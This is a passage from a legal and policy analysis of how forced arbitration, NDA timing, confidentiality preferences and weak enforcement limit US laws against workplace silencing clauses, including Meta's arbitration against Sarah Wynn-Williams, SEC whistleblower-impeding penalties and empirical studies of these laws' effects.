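Many workers who sign a silencing clause also agree to forced arbitration, often in the same document. An arbitrator may then hear both the worker's harassment claim and the employer's claim that the worker broke the silencing clause. Several states tried to ban forced arbitration of harassment claims when they restricted silencing clauses, so that these cases would be heard in open court.

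State laws restricting arbitration of harassment claims conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The Act requires courts to enforce an arbitration agreement unless there is a reason that would invalidate any contract, such as fraud or someone having signed it at gunpoint. If a state passes a special rule against arbitration, the federal Act overrides it, which lawyers call preemption.

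New York's 2018 law barred employers from requiring arbitration of sexual harassment claims, "except where inconsistent with federal law". In 2019, a federal judge held in *Latif v. Morgan Stanley* that the ban was inconsistent with federal law and sent a former bank employee's harassment and discrimination claims to arbitration.

New Jersey tried a less direct approach. Another section of the 2019 bill that later protected Savage voided any employment contract term that waived a "substantive or procedural right or remedy" for discrimination, retaliation or harassment. The section did not mention arbitration, but arbitration agreements waive a procedural right, the right to a jury trial in court. The US Supreme Court had held in 2017 that states may not target arbitration indirectly by singling out its defining features. In 2021 a federal judge barred New Jersey from applying the section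 to arbitration agreements that the federal Act governs.

A 2019 California law, AB 51, made it unlawful, and potentially a crime, for an employer to require workers to sign an arbitration agreement as a condition of a job, but let courts go on enforcing agreements that workers had signed. The state argued that the Federal Arbitration Act protects agreements once they exist and doesn't govern how employers obtain them. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted most of this argument in 2021. The panel then reheard the case, one judge changed sides, and in February 2023 it ruled two to one against the state in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*. The majority reasoned that punishing employers for making arbitration agreements would discourage contracts that Congress wanted to protect. It also noted that an employer could be prosecuted for obtaining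 a contract that the courts would then enforce.

The silencing laws do not have this problem. Washington's $10,000 penalty for asking a worker to sign a forbidden silencing clause works much like AB 51, but no federal statute protects silencing clauses the way arbitration agreements are protected. New Jersey is the clearest comparison, because its bill's section on concealment survived while the section on procedural rights largely did not.

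### The 2022 federal arbitration law

Congress could restrict forced arbitration where the states could not, because it can amend the Federal Arbitration Act. The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act (EFAA) became law on 3 March 2022. According to BARBRI (2023), a legal training company, it lets people who bring these claims invalidate arbitration agreements and promises not to join a class action, if they signed them before the dispute. They can still choose to arbitrate if they prefer privacy. A court decides whether the EFAA applies, even if the contract assigns that question to an arbitrator.

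The EFAA covers a "case" that "relates to" a sexual harassment or assault dispute. In *Johnson v. Everyrealm* (2023), a former employee of a technology company sued over sexual harassment, race discrimination, pay and retaliation. The company wanted to send everything except the harassment claim to arbitration. Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, refused because Congress had written "case" rather than "claim". Many other courts have followed this decision, but some have sent clearly unrelated claims, such as wage claims, to arbitration.

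Courts also disagree about how much a worker must allege. In a companion case, *Yost v. Everyrealm*, Engelmayer found the harassment allegations too weak to state a plausible claim, so the EFAA did not apply and the rest of the case went to arbitration. In *Diaz-Roa v. Hermes Law* (2024), another judge of the same court held that a harassment claim need only be non-frivolous. The difference matters most to workers who have little evidence at the outset because the employer holds the records.

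The EFAA applies only to arbitration agreements made before the dispute arose, and only to disputes or claims that arose or accrued after it became law. Courts have therefore had to decide when a dispute begins. In *Famuyide v. Chipotle* (2024), a restaurant worker alleged that a colleague had sexually assaulted her in 2021. Chipotle argued that the dispute began then, too early for the EFAA to apply. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because an assault by one worker on another does not by itself create a disagreement between the victim and the employer.

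A California appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Kader v. Southern California Medical Center* (2024). The worker had signed an arbitration agreement after the alleged harassment began but before he complained to the state's civil rights agency. The court held that a dispute starts when one side asserts a right, claim or demand and the other resists. The agreement therefore predated the dispute, and the worker could stay in court.

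This approach can also hurt workers. In *Cornelius v. CVS Pharmacy* (2025), the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, held that an internal complaint can start a dispute if the employer opposes it, in words or by conduct. The worker had complained and left before the EFAA took effect in March 2022, so the law did not help her, even though she sued afterward.

The Speak Out Act also applies only to clauses agreed to "before the dispute arises", so courts may well borrow these rulings. In the earlier example, an employee suffered harassment in March, signed a severance agreement in June and filed a complaint in September. Under *Kader*, the clause predates the dispute and is unenforceable. If she had also reported the manager to human resources in April and the company had rejected her complaint, the dispute would have begun before she signed under *Cornelius*, and she would lose federal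 protection for her speech because she had complained internally.

The EFAA helps workers only in cases that involve sexual harassment or assault. An AI company could still take a researcher to arbitration for publicly criticising its safety practices, which is why a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers has its own provision on arbitration.

### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

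A case in March 2025 showed how quickly an employer can use arbitration to stop someone from speaking. Sarah Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017, when she was director of global public policy. Her severance agreement barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and sent disputes to arbitration. She received $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

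Wynn-Williams then wrote a memoir, *Careless People*, which accuses senior executives of sexual harassment and describes Meta's alleged efforts to win favour with Chinese officials. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that the book is full of inaccuracies.

The most detailed account of the arbitration comes from Wynn-Williams's lawyers, in Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Meta filed its emergency request on 7 March 2025. An arbitrator held a hearing without her on 11 March, the day the book came out, and issued an order the next day. Her lawyers say that Meta sent notice only to a 2017 email address that it knew she no longer used, but later delivered the order to her current one and to her home.

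The order required her to stop promoting the book, stop making disparaging or critical comments about Meta, and retract earlier ones as far as she could. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it applied whether or not she believed the comments were true. The arbitrator found that Meta would probably win its contract claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order, according to Publishers Lunch (2025), a book trade newsletter. He did not have to decide whether anything in the book was false.

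Meta had also asked for an order against the publisher, but the publisher had never signed the severance agreement and went on selling the book, which became a bestseller. The book's author, who was best placed to answer questions about it, could not promote it.

Six days after the arbitrator issued the order, Wynn-Williams asked him to withdraw it, and he refused. According to her lawyers, he wrote that she was "not permitted to engage in informal discussions with legislators" because they might repeat her allegations in public. She testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April anyway. But legislators and their staff often learn about a problem in informal conversations before anyone arranges a hearing, so this reading of the clause would seriously hinder a worker trying to warn Congress.

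A second arbitrator took over in May 2025 to decide the main claim, and left the order in place. Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement. In March 2026 it also asked for $1,500 for each alleged breach of the order, based on public events where her lawyers say she discussed neither Meta nor the book. In May 2026 she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales. Her lawyers had asked the organisers not to sell the book there. Meta asked for further sanctions, citing press reports that the publicity had increased sales.

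In June 2026 she sued in federal court in California to have the order set aside and the arbitration stopped. Meta said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that she was "trying to use the legal process to sell books". She argues first that the order is an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it forbids speech before anyone has decided whether the speech is unlawful. American courts very rarely allow such orders. The arbitration rules in her contract let an arbitrator grant only what a court could grant, so she says the arbitrator exceeded his powers. Meta's best answer is probably that she agreed to keep quiet and accepted the money.

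Her second argument relies on the EFAA. Her lawyers say the dispute is about what she disclosed in 2025, eight years after she signed the severance agreement, and relates to sexual harassment because the book describes harassment. But Meta can argue that any harassment dispute arose in 2017, before she signed and long before the EFAA existed. Wynn-Williams says Facebook was already investigating one of the executives when it fired her, before she could submit her own documents. Under *Kader*, that sequence may help her, but she must still show that a contract claim about a book on many subjects "relates to" harassment.

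The newer laws against silencing agreements fit her case badly. California extended its rule to separation agreements only in a 2021 act. In July 2024 a judge at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects collective action by workers, found that Meta had unlawfully imposed silencing clauses on more than 7,000 employees it laid off in 2022 (DiFeliciantonio, 2024, *Meta nondisclosure layoff pacts violated law, judge rules*). But labour law generally excludes managers and supervisors, so a former director probably could not rely on it.

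Meta's public promises have not protected her so far either. In 2018 the company said it would stop forcing sexual harassment claims into arbitration. In 2022 it told shareholders that it did not enforce nondisparagement clauses to prevent discussion of unlawful workplace conduct. Her lawyers argue that Meta must keep these promises because she relied on them. If they lose, employees at AI companies will have reason to doubt similar assurances about old exit agreements.

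When the order was issued, labour experts told the Californian broadcaster KQED that they expected Meta's effort to fail. A federal judge heard arguments on lifting the order in August 2026, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. On 4 December 2026, almost 21 months after the emergency ruling, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) still described the former employee as under a gag order. She had written in The Guardian the week before, "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them."

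### Wording that works in court and in arbitration

Arbitrators are supposed to apply state law, including laws on silencing clauses. Since these laws do not single out arbitration, the Federal Arbitration Act gives an arbitrator no reason to ignore them. But if the arbitrator misreads one, a court will usually let the mistake stand, because federal law allows courts to overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. A state can therefore give a worker a good defence but cannot ensure that a judge hears it.

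The Speak Out Act has a related weakness. It only stops clauses from being "judicially enforceable", so an arbitrator might still enforce them. A worker could argue that an arbitrator's order has legal force only when a court confirms it, and that confirming it would be judicial enforcement. That may be right, but the worker might already have stopped talking by the time a court agreed. The EFAA is better drafted on this point because it requires a court, rather than an arbitrator, to decide whether it applies.

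Congress could also have avoided the argument about when a dispute "arises" by covering any agreement between an employer and an employee, as Washington's act does. Courts there need not decide whether the worker signed before or after a disagreement began. A legislature can still exempt settlements by naming them, as California does in its hiring and exit rule.

None of the laws against silencing agreements specifically limits emergency orders, so a worker with an excellent defence under any of them can still spend many months under an order that an arbitrator issued in less than a week. Legislators could forbid courts and arbitrators to restrain a worker's speech until they have decided whether the statute protects it. A state rule of that kind might face a preemption challenge as applied to arbitrators, so a federal law would be safer.

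## How employers keep workers quiet despite the laws

An employer can often keep a worker quiet without breaking any of these laws. It can time the agreement so that the law does not apply, get the worker to request secrecy, or leave an unenforceable clause in the contract and rely on the worker to obey it. Lawyers who negotiate settlements have described some of these tactics from experience. Others are loopholes that lawyers noticed when they read the statutes, and there is little evidence of how often employers use them. It is hard to count how often any of these tactics are used, because an agreement that silences a worker rarely becomes public.

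### Choosing when to sign

The Speak Out Act applies only to clauses signed before a dispute, so an employer can wait until a dispute arises and then seek an NDA in the settlement. Kelley Drye's *The Fall of the NDA* (2022) reminded employers of this nine days after the Act took effect. Congress left settlements out on purpose, although some of the agreements that provoked the reforms were settlements. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ambra Battilana Gutierrez, then 22, signed an eighteen-page agreement in April 2015, weeks after Harvey Weinstein sexually assaulted her, and received $1 million for her silence. Her English was poor, and she recalled that the words were "super-difficult to understand". The Act would not have helped her, because she signed the agreement after the dispute arose.

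Employers can also ask for silence after a worker complains but before anyone settles. Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Why We Need Law Reform to Stop the Misuse of NDAs* reports that people are signing permanent NDAs before a mediation or investigation, when confidentiality would ordinarily last only as long as the process. The evidence is Australian and comes from an article arguing for reform, but an American employer could try the same thing. Suppose a worker reports her manager, the company denies that anything happened, and human resources then asks her to sign a permanent NDA before it investigates further. Under the reasoning in *Cornelius*, the Speak Out Act would not apply because the dispute has already begun, but Washington's act would, since it has no such timing limit.

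California restricts secrecy in settlements only after the worker has filed a claim in court or with an agency. The Legislature kept that limit when it widened the rule in 2021. Lawyers noticed the gap when they first read SB 820. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, observed that the rule appeared to leave out settlements where a worker's lawyer had sent a demand letter but had not yet filed a claim. Hinshaw's *The 12 Days of California Labor and Employment Series* listed settlements before litigation among the law's exceptions. A company can therefore keep what happened secret by settling after it receives the letter but before the worker files a claim in court or a complaint with the state's civil rights agency.

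These firms were interpreting the statute, not reporting how employers used it. Better evidence that the gap matters comes from lawyers who represent workers. Outten & Golden's *A Forced Reckoning With NDA's* (2024) recommends that California clients who want to speak freely file an administrative charge before any talks begin, so that confidentiality is "off the table". That is good advice for a worker who already has a lawyer, but a company that learns of a problem through its own complaint process can make an offer before the worker has found one.

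Forced arbitration could widen the gap. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 331 (Leyva)*, the exception to the state's exit rule covers settlements of claims filed in an "alternative dispute resolution forum", which would include arbitration. The settlement rule does not mention such claims. A worker whose contract keeps her out of court could therefore end up with a settlement that neither rule restricts, unless she also files with an agency. Legislators could fix this by dropping the filing requirement, which the laws in Washington and New Jersey do not have.

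### The complainant's preference

New York and Illinois allow secrecy in a settlement if the worker wants it. But according to the law firm Outten & Golden, many New York employers will not negotiate unless the worker prefers confidentiality, and both sides tend to assume from the start that she is open to it. The firm says this has "drastically limited" the law's effect.

Suppose an employer offers a worker $80,000 if she accepts a secrecy clause and nothing if she doesn't. She would rather take the money and stay free to talk, but she signs a statement that confidentiality is her preference. The statement is true in the sense that she preferred the whole deal to no deal. Giving her 21 days to consider the offer doesn't change its terms.

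Some victims want privacy. Gloria Allred, a well-known lawyer for harassment plaintiffs, wrote after the Weinstein scandal that many do not want their relatives, coworkers or future employers to know what happened. Engstrom and colleagues also quote lawyers who defend secrecy because it gives victims something to sell. Debra Katz, who also represents victims, and her colleague Hannah Alejandro told the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2019 that without this leverage victims would be "dramatically less likely to secure settlements". Mike Delikat, who defends employers, saw "no middle ground" and thought an employer that could not get silence would not pay.

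Other lawyers doubt that victims are usually the ones who ask for confidentiality. In The Nation's *How to End the Silence Around Sexual-Harassment Settlements*, the Boston lawyer Rebecca Pontikes indicated that no plaintiff had asked her for silence in 20 years of practice. She had recently represented a student who was assaulted while studying abroad and wanted to join a march where survivors often speak. The university's side put a confidentiality clause in the settlement, and Pontikes negotiated an exception for the march. She and her client still had to meet beforehand to go over what was safe to say.

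In *No Longer Silent*, the law professor Kotkin calls the preference rule an "escape hatch" and proposes abolishing it for every discrimination claim filed with a court or agency. But a single rule will suit some victims badly. After reviewing research by the legal scholar Gilat Bachar, Shatzman (2022) concluded in *Will NDAs Survive the #MeToo Era* that legislators should consider marginalised victims in particular, who may weigh privacy against publicity differently and may be least able to speak up for themselves.

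Privacy alone is a weak argument for the preference rule, because New Jersey's one-sided rule also protects privacy. But New Jersey's rule prevents workers from selling a binding promise of silence, so the case for the preference rule depends mostly on bargaining power.

Allred and Katz know a great deal about how these negotiations go, but lawyers who take a share of the settlement earn more when employers pay extra for silence. Both were also predicting what employers would do if they could no longer buy it. Engstrom and colleagues tested this in Los Angeles and found that cases still settled after SB 820, which is evidence against the most alarming version of the prediction. When a worker sells her silence, it also matters to the next person in the job, who has no say in the agreement and gets none of the money.

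A 2023 New York bill, the Stop Silencing Survivors Act, would have removed the preference rule, but the legislature passed a competing bill that kept the rule and limited the penalties for speaking. Illinois requires the employer to pay separately for confidentiality. The worker can then see what the employer thinks her silence is worth, but the employer can still refuse to settle without confidentiality.

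Workers can sometimes bargain for exceptions. Outten & Golden suggests asking for permission to talk to family and therapists, or to describe the events without naming the employer. People considering a job at that company would learn very little from an account that doesn't name it.

### Hidden amounts and fixed damages

California and Washington both let the parties keep the settlement amount secret. Kotkin would end this exception too. Outsiders can learn something about the complaint from the amount. A company that pays $5,000 may only want to avoid a lawyer's bill, while one that pays $1 million is probably worried about what a trial would reveal. If a worker can describe the harassment but not the payment, people have less reason to believe her.

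Vague drafting can also make a narrow secrecy term look broad. The Australian Lawyers Alliance describes clauses that make the "terms of the settlement" confidential. Some lawyers claim that these clauses leave the victim free to talk about the experience, but someone who signed one could easily think otherwise. An American employer that may lawfully hide only the settlement amount could use similar wording to keep a worker quiet about much more, though this is a prediction, not a documented American practice. A legislature could prevent this misunderstanding by requiring the clause to state plainly what the worker may still say.

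Parties might also reword a settlement to get around the 2017 tax rule, which denies a deduction for confidential harassment settlements. Engstrom and colleagues cite the tax writer Robert Wood's prediction that parties would state that no part of the payment was for sexual harassment. If the IRS believed the statement, the employer would keep both its NDA and its deduction.

Fixed damages are better documented. Few ordinary confidentiality agreements include them, but Meta is seeking $50,000 from Sarah Wynn-Williams for each breach of her severance agreement. At that rate, sixteen critical comments would cost her $800,000, more than the $780,000 she received for signing. The employer does not need to prove that any comment caused it a financial loss. Because workers can calculate what they might owe before deciding whether to speak, the term deters them even if nobody ever sues.

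New York's 2023 amendment discourages fixed damages for breaking confidentiality by making the worker's promise not to sue unenforceable if the settlement contains them. Outten & Golden called the agreements that remained "largely toothless" and wondered whether employers would keep asking for them. That description may overstate the change, because the amendment does not stop an employer from suing for losses it can prove or seeking an injunction, and a worker who has signed a confidentiality clause may not know that breaking it now carries less risk.

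### Another state's law, or a different kind of lawsuit

Employers can write contracts that apply the law of a state with weaker protections. California, Washington and Illinois have passed laws against this. Section 925 of California's Labor Code lets employees who mainly live and work in the state cancel terms that would move a California dispute elsewhere or deprive them of the protection of California law, if the employer required those terms as a condition of the job. But the section does not apply if the employee's own lawyer negotiated the term, and many sought-after engineers hire lawyers to look over their contracts. It also may not cover exit agreements, because employees don't sign them to get or keep a job. An engineer who works from Nevada for a San Francisco company cannot rely on it.

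An employer, or the manager whom a worker has accused, can still sue the worker for defamation over a statement that they say is false. The carve-outs described so far don't prevent this because they limit only what employers can do with silencing clauses, and a defamation suit does not depend on a contract. True statements are not defamatory, but harassment often happens without witnesses, and the worker may have to defend her account in court for years.

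Section 47.1 of California's Civil Code, in force since 2024, partly addresses the threat of defamation suits. It protects people who speak without malice about sexual assault, harassment or discrimination they experienced, and lets those who defeat a defamation suit recover their legal fees and up to three times their losses. Like the laws against silencing agreements, it covers only certain subjects, so someone who accuses an AI company of hiding a dangerous test result would have to rely on more general protections for public debate.

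### Why unenforceable clauses still work

Employers may be able to keep workers quiet just by leaving old contracts unchanged. The law firm Kelley Drye advised them to do this after the Speak Out Act, because getting everyone to sign new contracts could be impossible. The advice is legally sound, since the Act has no penalty for keeping an unenforceable clause. But employers could have emailed their staff to explain which promises could no longer be enforced. Without that explanation, a worker who rereads her old contract will see a promise never to discuss the company's affairs, with no mention of the exception Congress made.

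A worker has to decide whether to speak based on what she thinks a court would do. If she believes there is a one in ten chance of owing $50,000, speaking has an expected cost of $5,000, and she usually gains nothing by warning other people. The true chance may be zero, but the employer's lawyers, who probably know that, have no reason to tell her.

The most detailed official account of this problem is *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (March 2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Two House members had asked how NDAs affect reports to federal agencies. GAO interviewed officials at the IRS, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraud and unfair competition, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It also interviewed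 specialists at six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers.

Most of these specialists told the GAO that an NDA can discourage reports if it is too restrictive or does not state which reports it allows. They explained that courts will probably not enforce very broad NDAs, but that workers may not understand this and may never raise their concerns. Specialists also mentioned legal fees and blacklisting as deterrents, so a worker who knows her NDA is unenforceable may still keep quiet.

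The GAO used "most" to mean at least four of the six organisations, which it chose for their experience and partly through referrals. Three of them, Whistleblower Aid, the Government Accountability Project and the Project on Government Oversight, support whistleblowers, so they probably meet many frightened people. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and the Society for Corporate Compliance and Ethics have less obvious reasons to exaggerate. The sixth was the House's whistleblower office.

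Interviews like these are good evidence that unenforceable clauses deter some people, and they help explain how. But they can't show how many people keep quiet, or how many would have spoken if they had understood the law. The GAO did not survey workers who had signed NDAs, and organisations that assist whistleblowers rarely hear from people who read their contract and give up. Researchers could ask a random sample of workers what they think their contracts forbid, and run an experiment to test whether a clear notice changes their answers.

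FTC officials told the GAO that some people had refused to cooperate with investigations, or had limited what they said, because of an NDA. Some NDAs also require signers to tell the company if law enforcement contacts them, which can give the company time to prepare its answers before investigators arrive.

The FTC has said publicly that contracts impeding its investigations are unenforceable, but the GAO does not list it among the agencies that take action against such contracts. OSHA has a little more leverage because it will not approve a settlement of a retaliation complaint, or close its investigation, unless the wording leaves the worker free to report to the government. This protects workers who have already complained to OSHA, but does not help those who are still reading their contracts and deciding whether to call.

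### Punishing the clause itself

The SEC can penalise a company for writing the clause. After the financial crisis, Congress created a programme to reward people who report securities violations, and in 2011 the SEC added Rule 21F-17. The rule, quoted in the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), forbids "any action to impede" people from contacting SEC staff directly to report a possible breach of securities law. A company breaks the rule if it enforces, or threatens to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report. The SEC also treats the wording of an agreement as a breach, even if nobody has tried to enforce it and the SEC knows of no one who kept quiet because of it.

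A confidentiality agreement can break the SEC's rule against impeding reports even if it lets people answer the agency's questions. J.P. Morgan asked some customers who had received settlements or credits to sign agreements that let them respond to the SEC but not contact it first, according to National Law Review's *SEC’s Record Sanction Against JP Morgan for Impeding Whistleblowing*. The company paid $18 million in January 2024, the highest penalty the SEC has imposed for impeding reports. Because the agreements covered clients rather than employees, the penalty is a poor guide to what a company would pay over an ordinary employment agreement.

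The investment firm Two Sigma made departing staff state that they had not complained to any government agency. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Penalizes Investment Adviser Two Sigma for Impeding Whistleblowing* quotes the SEC's reasoning that this could expose people who had complained and cost them their exit payments. Someone who had secretly reported the firm would have had to lie, reveal the report or give up the money. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in January 2025, but that also covered its failure to fix known weaknesses in its investment models (SEC, 2025).

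Foot Locker's clause was milder still. From 2020 to 2024, about 148 departing employees signed agreements that expressly allowed them to report to the SEC and take part in its investigations, but required them to give up any reward for doing so. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in larger cases, so an employee could lose millions. Foot Locker had to pay $148,000, even though the SEC knew of no one who had stayed silent as a result and the company had begun removing the clause before investigators contacted it.

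Foot Locker's agreements also show the limits of notices. The agreements stated that employees had a right to report, but the next sentence removed much of their incentive to do so. A law that only required employers to tell workers about their rights would have allowed this.

### A strong rule with uneven enforcement

The SEC brought 11 actions for impeding whistleblowers in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the most in any year of the programme, according to the GAO. That was about a third of the 32 actions it had brought from 2011 to November 2024. Seven companies settled on one day in September 2024 over employment, separation and other agreements, for a combined total of more than $3 million, the National Law Review reported. The SEC acknowledged that none of the companies it penalised that year had enforced its clause to stop someone from reporting, according to Cleary Gottlieb's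 *SEC FY 2024 Enforcement Results*. The law firm predicted that the SEC's new leadership would probably wind down these sweeps.

That seems to have happened. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes the May 2026 Foot Locker settlement as the first of its kind since January 2025 and the first under the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The whistleblower office reported its record year to Congress in 2024, but the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) mentions no actions for impeding reports.

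The SEC was also bringing fewer cases of every kind. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) counts 456 actions in fiscal 2025, down 22% from the year before, and the SEC (2026) announced 348 for fiscal 2026, down about another 24%. But cases under this rule fell much more steeply, from 11 in one year to none for the next sixteen months, so the general decline probably doesn't explain all of the drop. Although the rule's text did not change, an employer watching the SEC's enforcement would have had less to fear in 2025 than in 2024.

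The Foot Locker penalty was also small, at $1,000 for each agreement, and Debevoise suggests that this may become a benchmark. The seven companies in the 2024 sweep paid an average of more than $400,000 each. By one estimate, more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's old exit agreements. At Foot Locker's rate, a penalty for 500 agreements would be $500,000, far less than the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo alone put at risk by refusing to sign. At Washington's minimum of $10,000, it would be $5 million.

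Workers can also sue for Washington's penalty themselves, so enforcement doesn't depend on an agency's priorities. But a worker has to recognise that the clause is illegal and be willing to sue, and one who wrongly believes she must keep quiet is unlikely to do either.

The SEC can act without a complaint from anyone who signed, and it can examine every copy of a company's agreement at once. But its penalties generally go to the Treasury, and it pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. An employee who reported only a clause like Foot Locker's would get no reward if the penalty was $148,000.

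The SEC's rule also protects much less speech than Washington's law. It covers reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, so a company could still forbid workers from giving the same information to a newspaper. Washington's law lets workers tell anyone about the subjects on its list.

California's required notice addresses workers' ignorance of the law more directly than either penalty and costs employers almost nothing. But it appears only in new contracts, so someone who signed an older one and left years ago may never see it. Legislators could also require employers to write to former workers, as OpenAI did when it released people from its exit agreements.

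Penalties seem to influence the legal advice employers get. After the Speak Out Act, which carries no penalties, Kelley Drye told employers to leave old clauses in place. After Foot Locker, Debevoise told them to check employment and separation agreements, codes of conduct, compliance manuals and training materials, and to stop using old versions. In Washington, an article for defence lawyers, quoted by Outten & Golden, warned that employers could no longer "buy" victims' silence. These three pieces of advice don't show what employers did next, but they are consistent with companies removing clauses when keeping them costs money.

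Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, want Congress to copy the SEC's approach for AI companies. They argue that the current federal bills would make an NDA unenforceable against a whistleblower but would do nothing for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak. They write that "companies keep writing the unenforceable NDAs because they keep working." They cite the GAO for this claim, but state its finding more firmly than six sets of interviews allow. Even so, a penalty can be justified without knowing exactly how many people a clause deters, because an employer has little legitimate reason to keep asking for a promise of silence it cannot lawfully enforce.

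## What changed after the laws passed

A law that only makes silencing clauses unenforceable might change little if workers keep obeying them. Four research teams have tested this by comparing states that restricted the clauses with states that did not. Two teams looked at what workers disclosed, and both found that disclosures increased. The other two looked mainly at how employers responded, and their results seem hard to reconcile. One found that workplaces became safer and filled vacancies faster, while the other found that startups hired fewer women.

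### How the researchers compared states

Counting complaints before and after a law can't isolate its effect, because these laws followed the Weinstein scandal, which probably made people everywhere more willing to talk about harassment. All four teams therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in places without a law from the change in places with one. Suppose one state passes a law, a second does not, and researchers count how many of every 10,000 employer reviews mention harassment.

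| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| State without the law | 80 | 110 | +30 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | +20 |

Mentions rose by 50 in the first state. But they also rose by 30 in the second, which had no law, so the researchers would attribute only the remaining 20 to the law.

That is right only if mentions would have risen equally in both states without the law. If the #MeToo movement was stronger in the first state and would have added 40 mentions there anyway, the law added only 10. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, but researchers can check whether the two states followed the same trend before it passed.

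The law may also affect the second state. A national company might drop a clause from all its contracts after one state bans it, which would free workers elsewhere to speak. If that explains 10 of the second state's 30 extra mentions, the law added 30 in the first state, and the estimate of 20 is too low.

States also passed their laws in different years. A state that acted in 2020 is a fair comparison for one that acted in 2018 only until the end of 2019, as the economist Alexander Ljungqvist explained in *Discussion of "Non-Disclosure Agreements and the Market for Talent"* (2026). After that, researchers would be comparing two states that are both affected by such laws.

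### More criticism on Glassdoor

The most direct evidence that workers spoke more freely comes from Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, usually anonymously. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) analyses reviews from before and after California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. The Upjohn Institute, a research institute where Sojourner works, gives the main figures in its summary, *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

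The average employer's rating fell by about 6%, enough to take a 3.5-star company down to about 3.3. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The "Cons" section of reviews grew by about 8% and advice to management by 6%, while the "Pros" section stayed the same length. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves, and job seekers find less anonymous reviews more credible.

Ratings probably fell because people who had kept quiet about bad employers began to describe them, not because workplaces got worse. The drop was mostly at companies that already had low ratings, and negative information increased most in industries where NDAs are common. A general decline in working conditions would not obviously produce either pattern.

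The reviews can't show how much harassment took place or how many of the new complaints were accurate, and people who post on Glassdoor are not a random sample of workers. But they are encouraging evidence that a law on silencing clauses can change behaviour, even though many workers presumably never read it.

### More bad news in the press

Journalists also seem to have learned more. Holstead and colleagues counted business-press articles about 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021, and compared companies based in the same three states with those based elsewhere. The figures below come from their April 2025 manuscript, and the version published in *Contemporary Accounting Research* reports the same pattern.

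After the laws passed, companies in the three states gained about 0.24 news articles a quarter relative to companies in other states, or roughly one more a year. The average company had 3.9 articles a quarter. The increase was in non-financial news, especially about legal issues, corporate social responsibility and crime. News about earnings, dividends and other financial matters did not change significantly. This difference makes the laws a more convincing explanation, because they freed workers to discuss misconduct but not confidential financial information. A change in the local economy would probably have affected financial news too.

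The share of non-financial articles with a negative tone rose by one percentage point. Stock prices also reacted more strongly to negative articles than before, which suggests investors were learning something new from them.

The researchers then searched the full text of articles for signs that a journalist had spoken to an employee or an anonymous source. The number of such articles rose by 0.015 per company per quarter, or about one extra article each quarter for every 67 companies. The increase is small, and some of the anonymous sources may not have been employees.

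The study has only one year of data from before the first law, so its check on earlier trends covers four quarters. Its comparison group also includes companies in Washington and New York, which had passed narrower laws in 2018. The study counts Amazon as a company without a relevant law because its headquarters are in Seattle, even though the researchers cite a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* article that drew on Amazon employees to illustrate how employees' information reaches the public. If the narrower laws also encouraged people to speak, the true effect of such laws is larger than the estimate.

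Workers appear to have gone to regulators more often too. An early draft by Sockin and colleagues (2022) reported a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, found that whistleblowers prompted more OSHA safety inspections in states that had restricted NDAs.

### Faster hiring and fewer injuries

*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), presents a theory in which employers have more reason to fix problems they can no longer hide. When silencing clauses are common, job seekers can't tell whether a company with no public complaints treats people well or has silenced those it mistreated, so good employers gain less from treating people well. A single company has little to gain by dropping its NDAs because applicants usually won't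 know, but a law that restricts every company's NDAs could leave employers better off as a group.

The team tested this with 50.3 million job postings by listed companies from 2015 until the Speak Out Act became law in December 2022. They compared vacancies for the same occupation at the same company in different states. A retailer's nationwide hiring freeze, for example, would affect its shops on both sides of the comparison and so would not distort the result.

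Vacancies closed 2.1% faster in the thirteen states that the team counted as having passed laws. Postings there had previously stayed up for 38.5 days on average, so this saved less than a day per job. The effect was about 3% when the team compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. The number of postings did not change significantly. The team measured when companies took down postings, so some of these vacancies may have been abandoned rather than filled.

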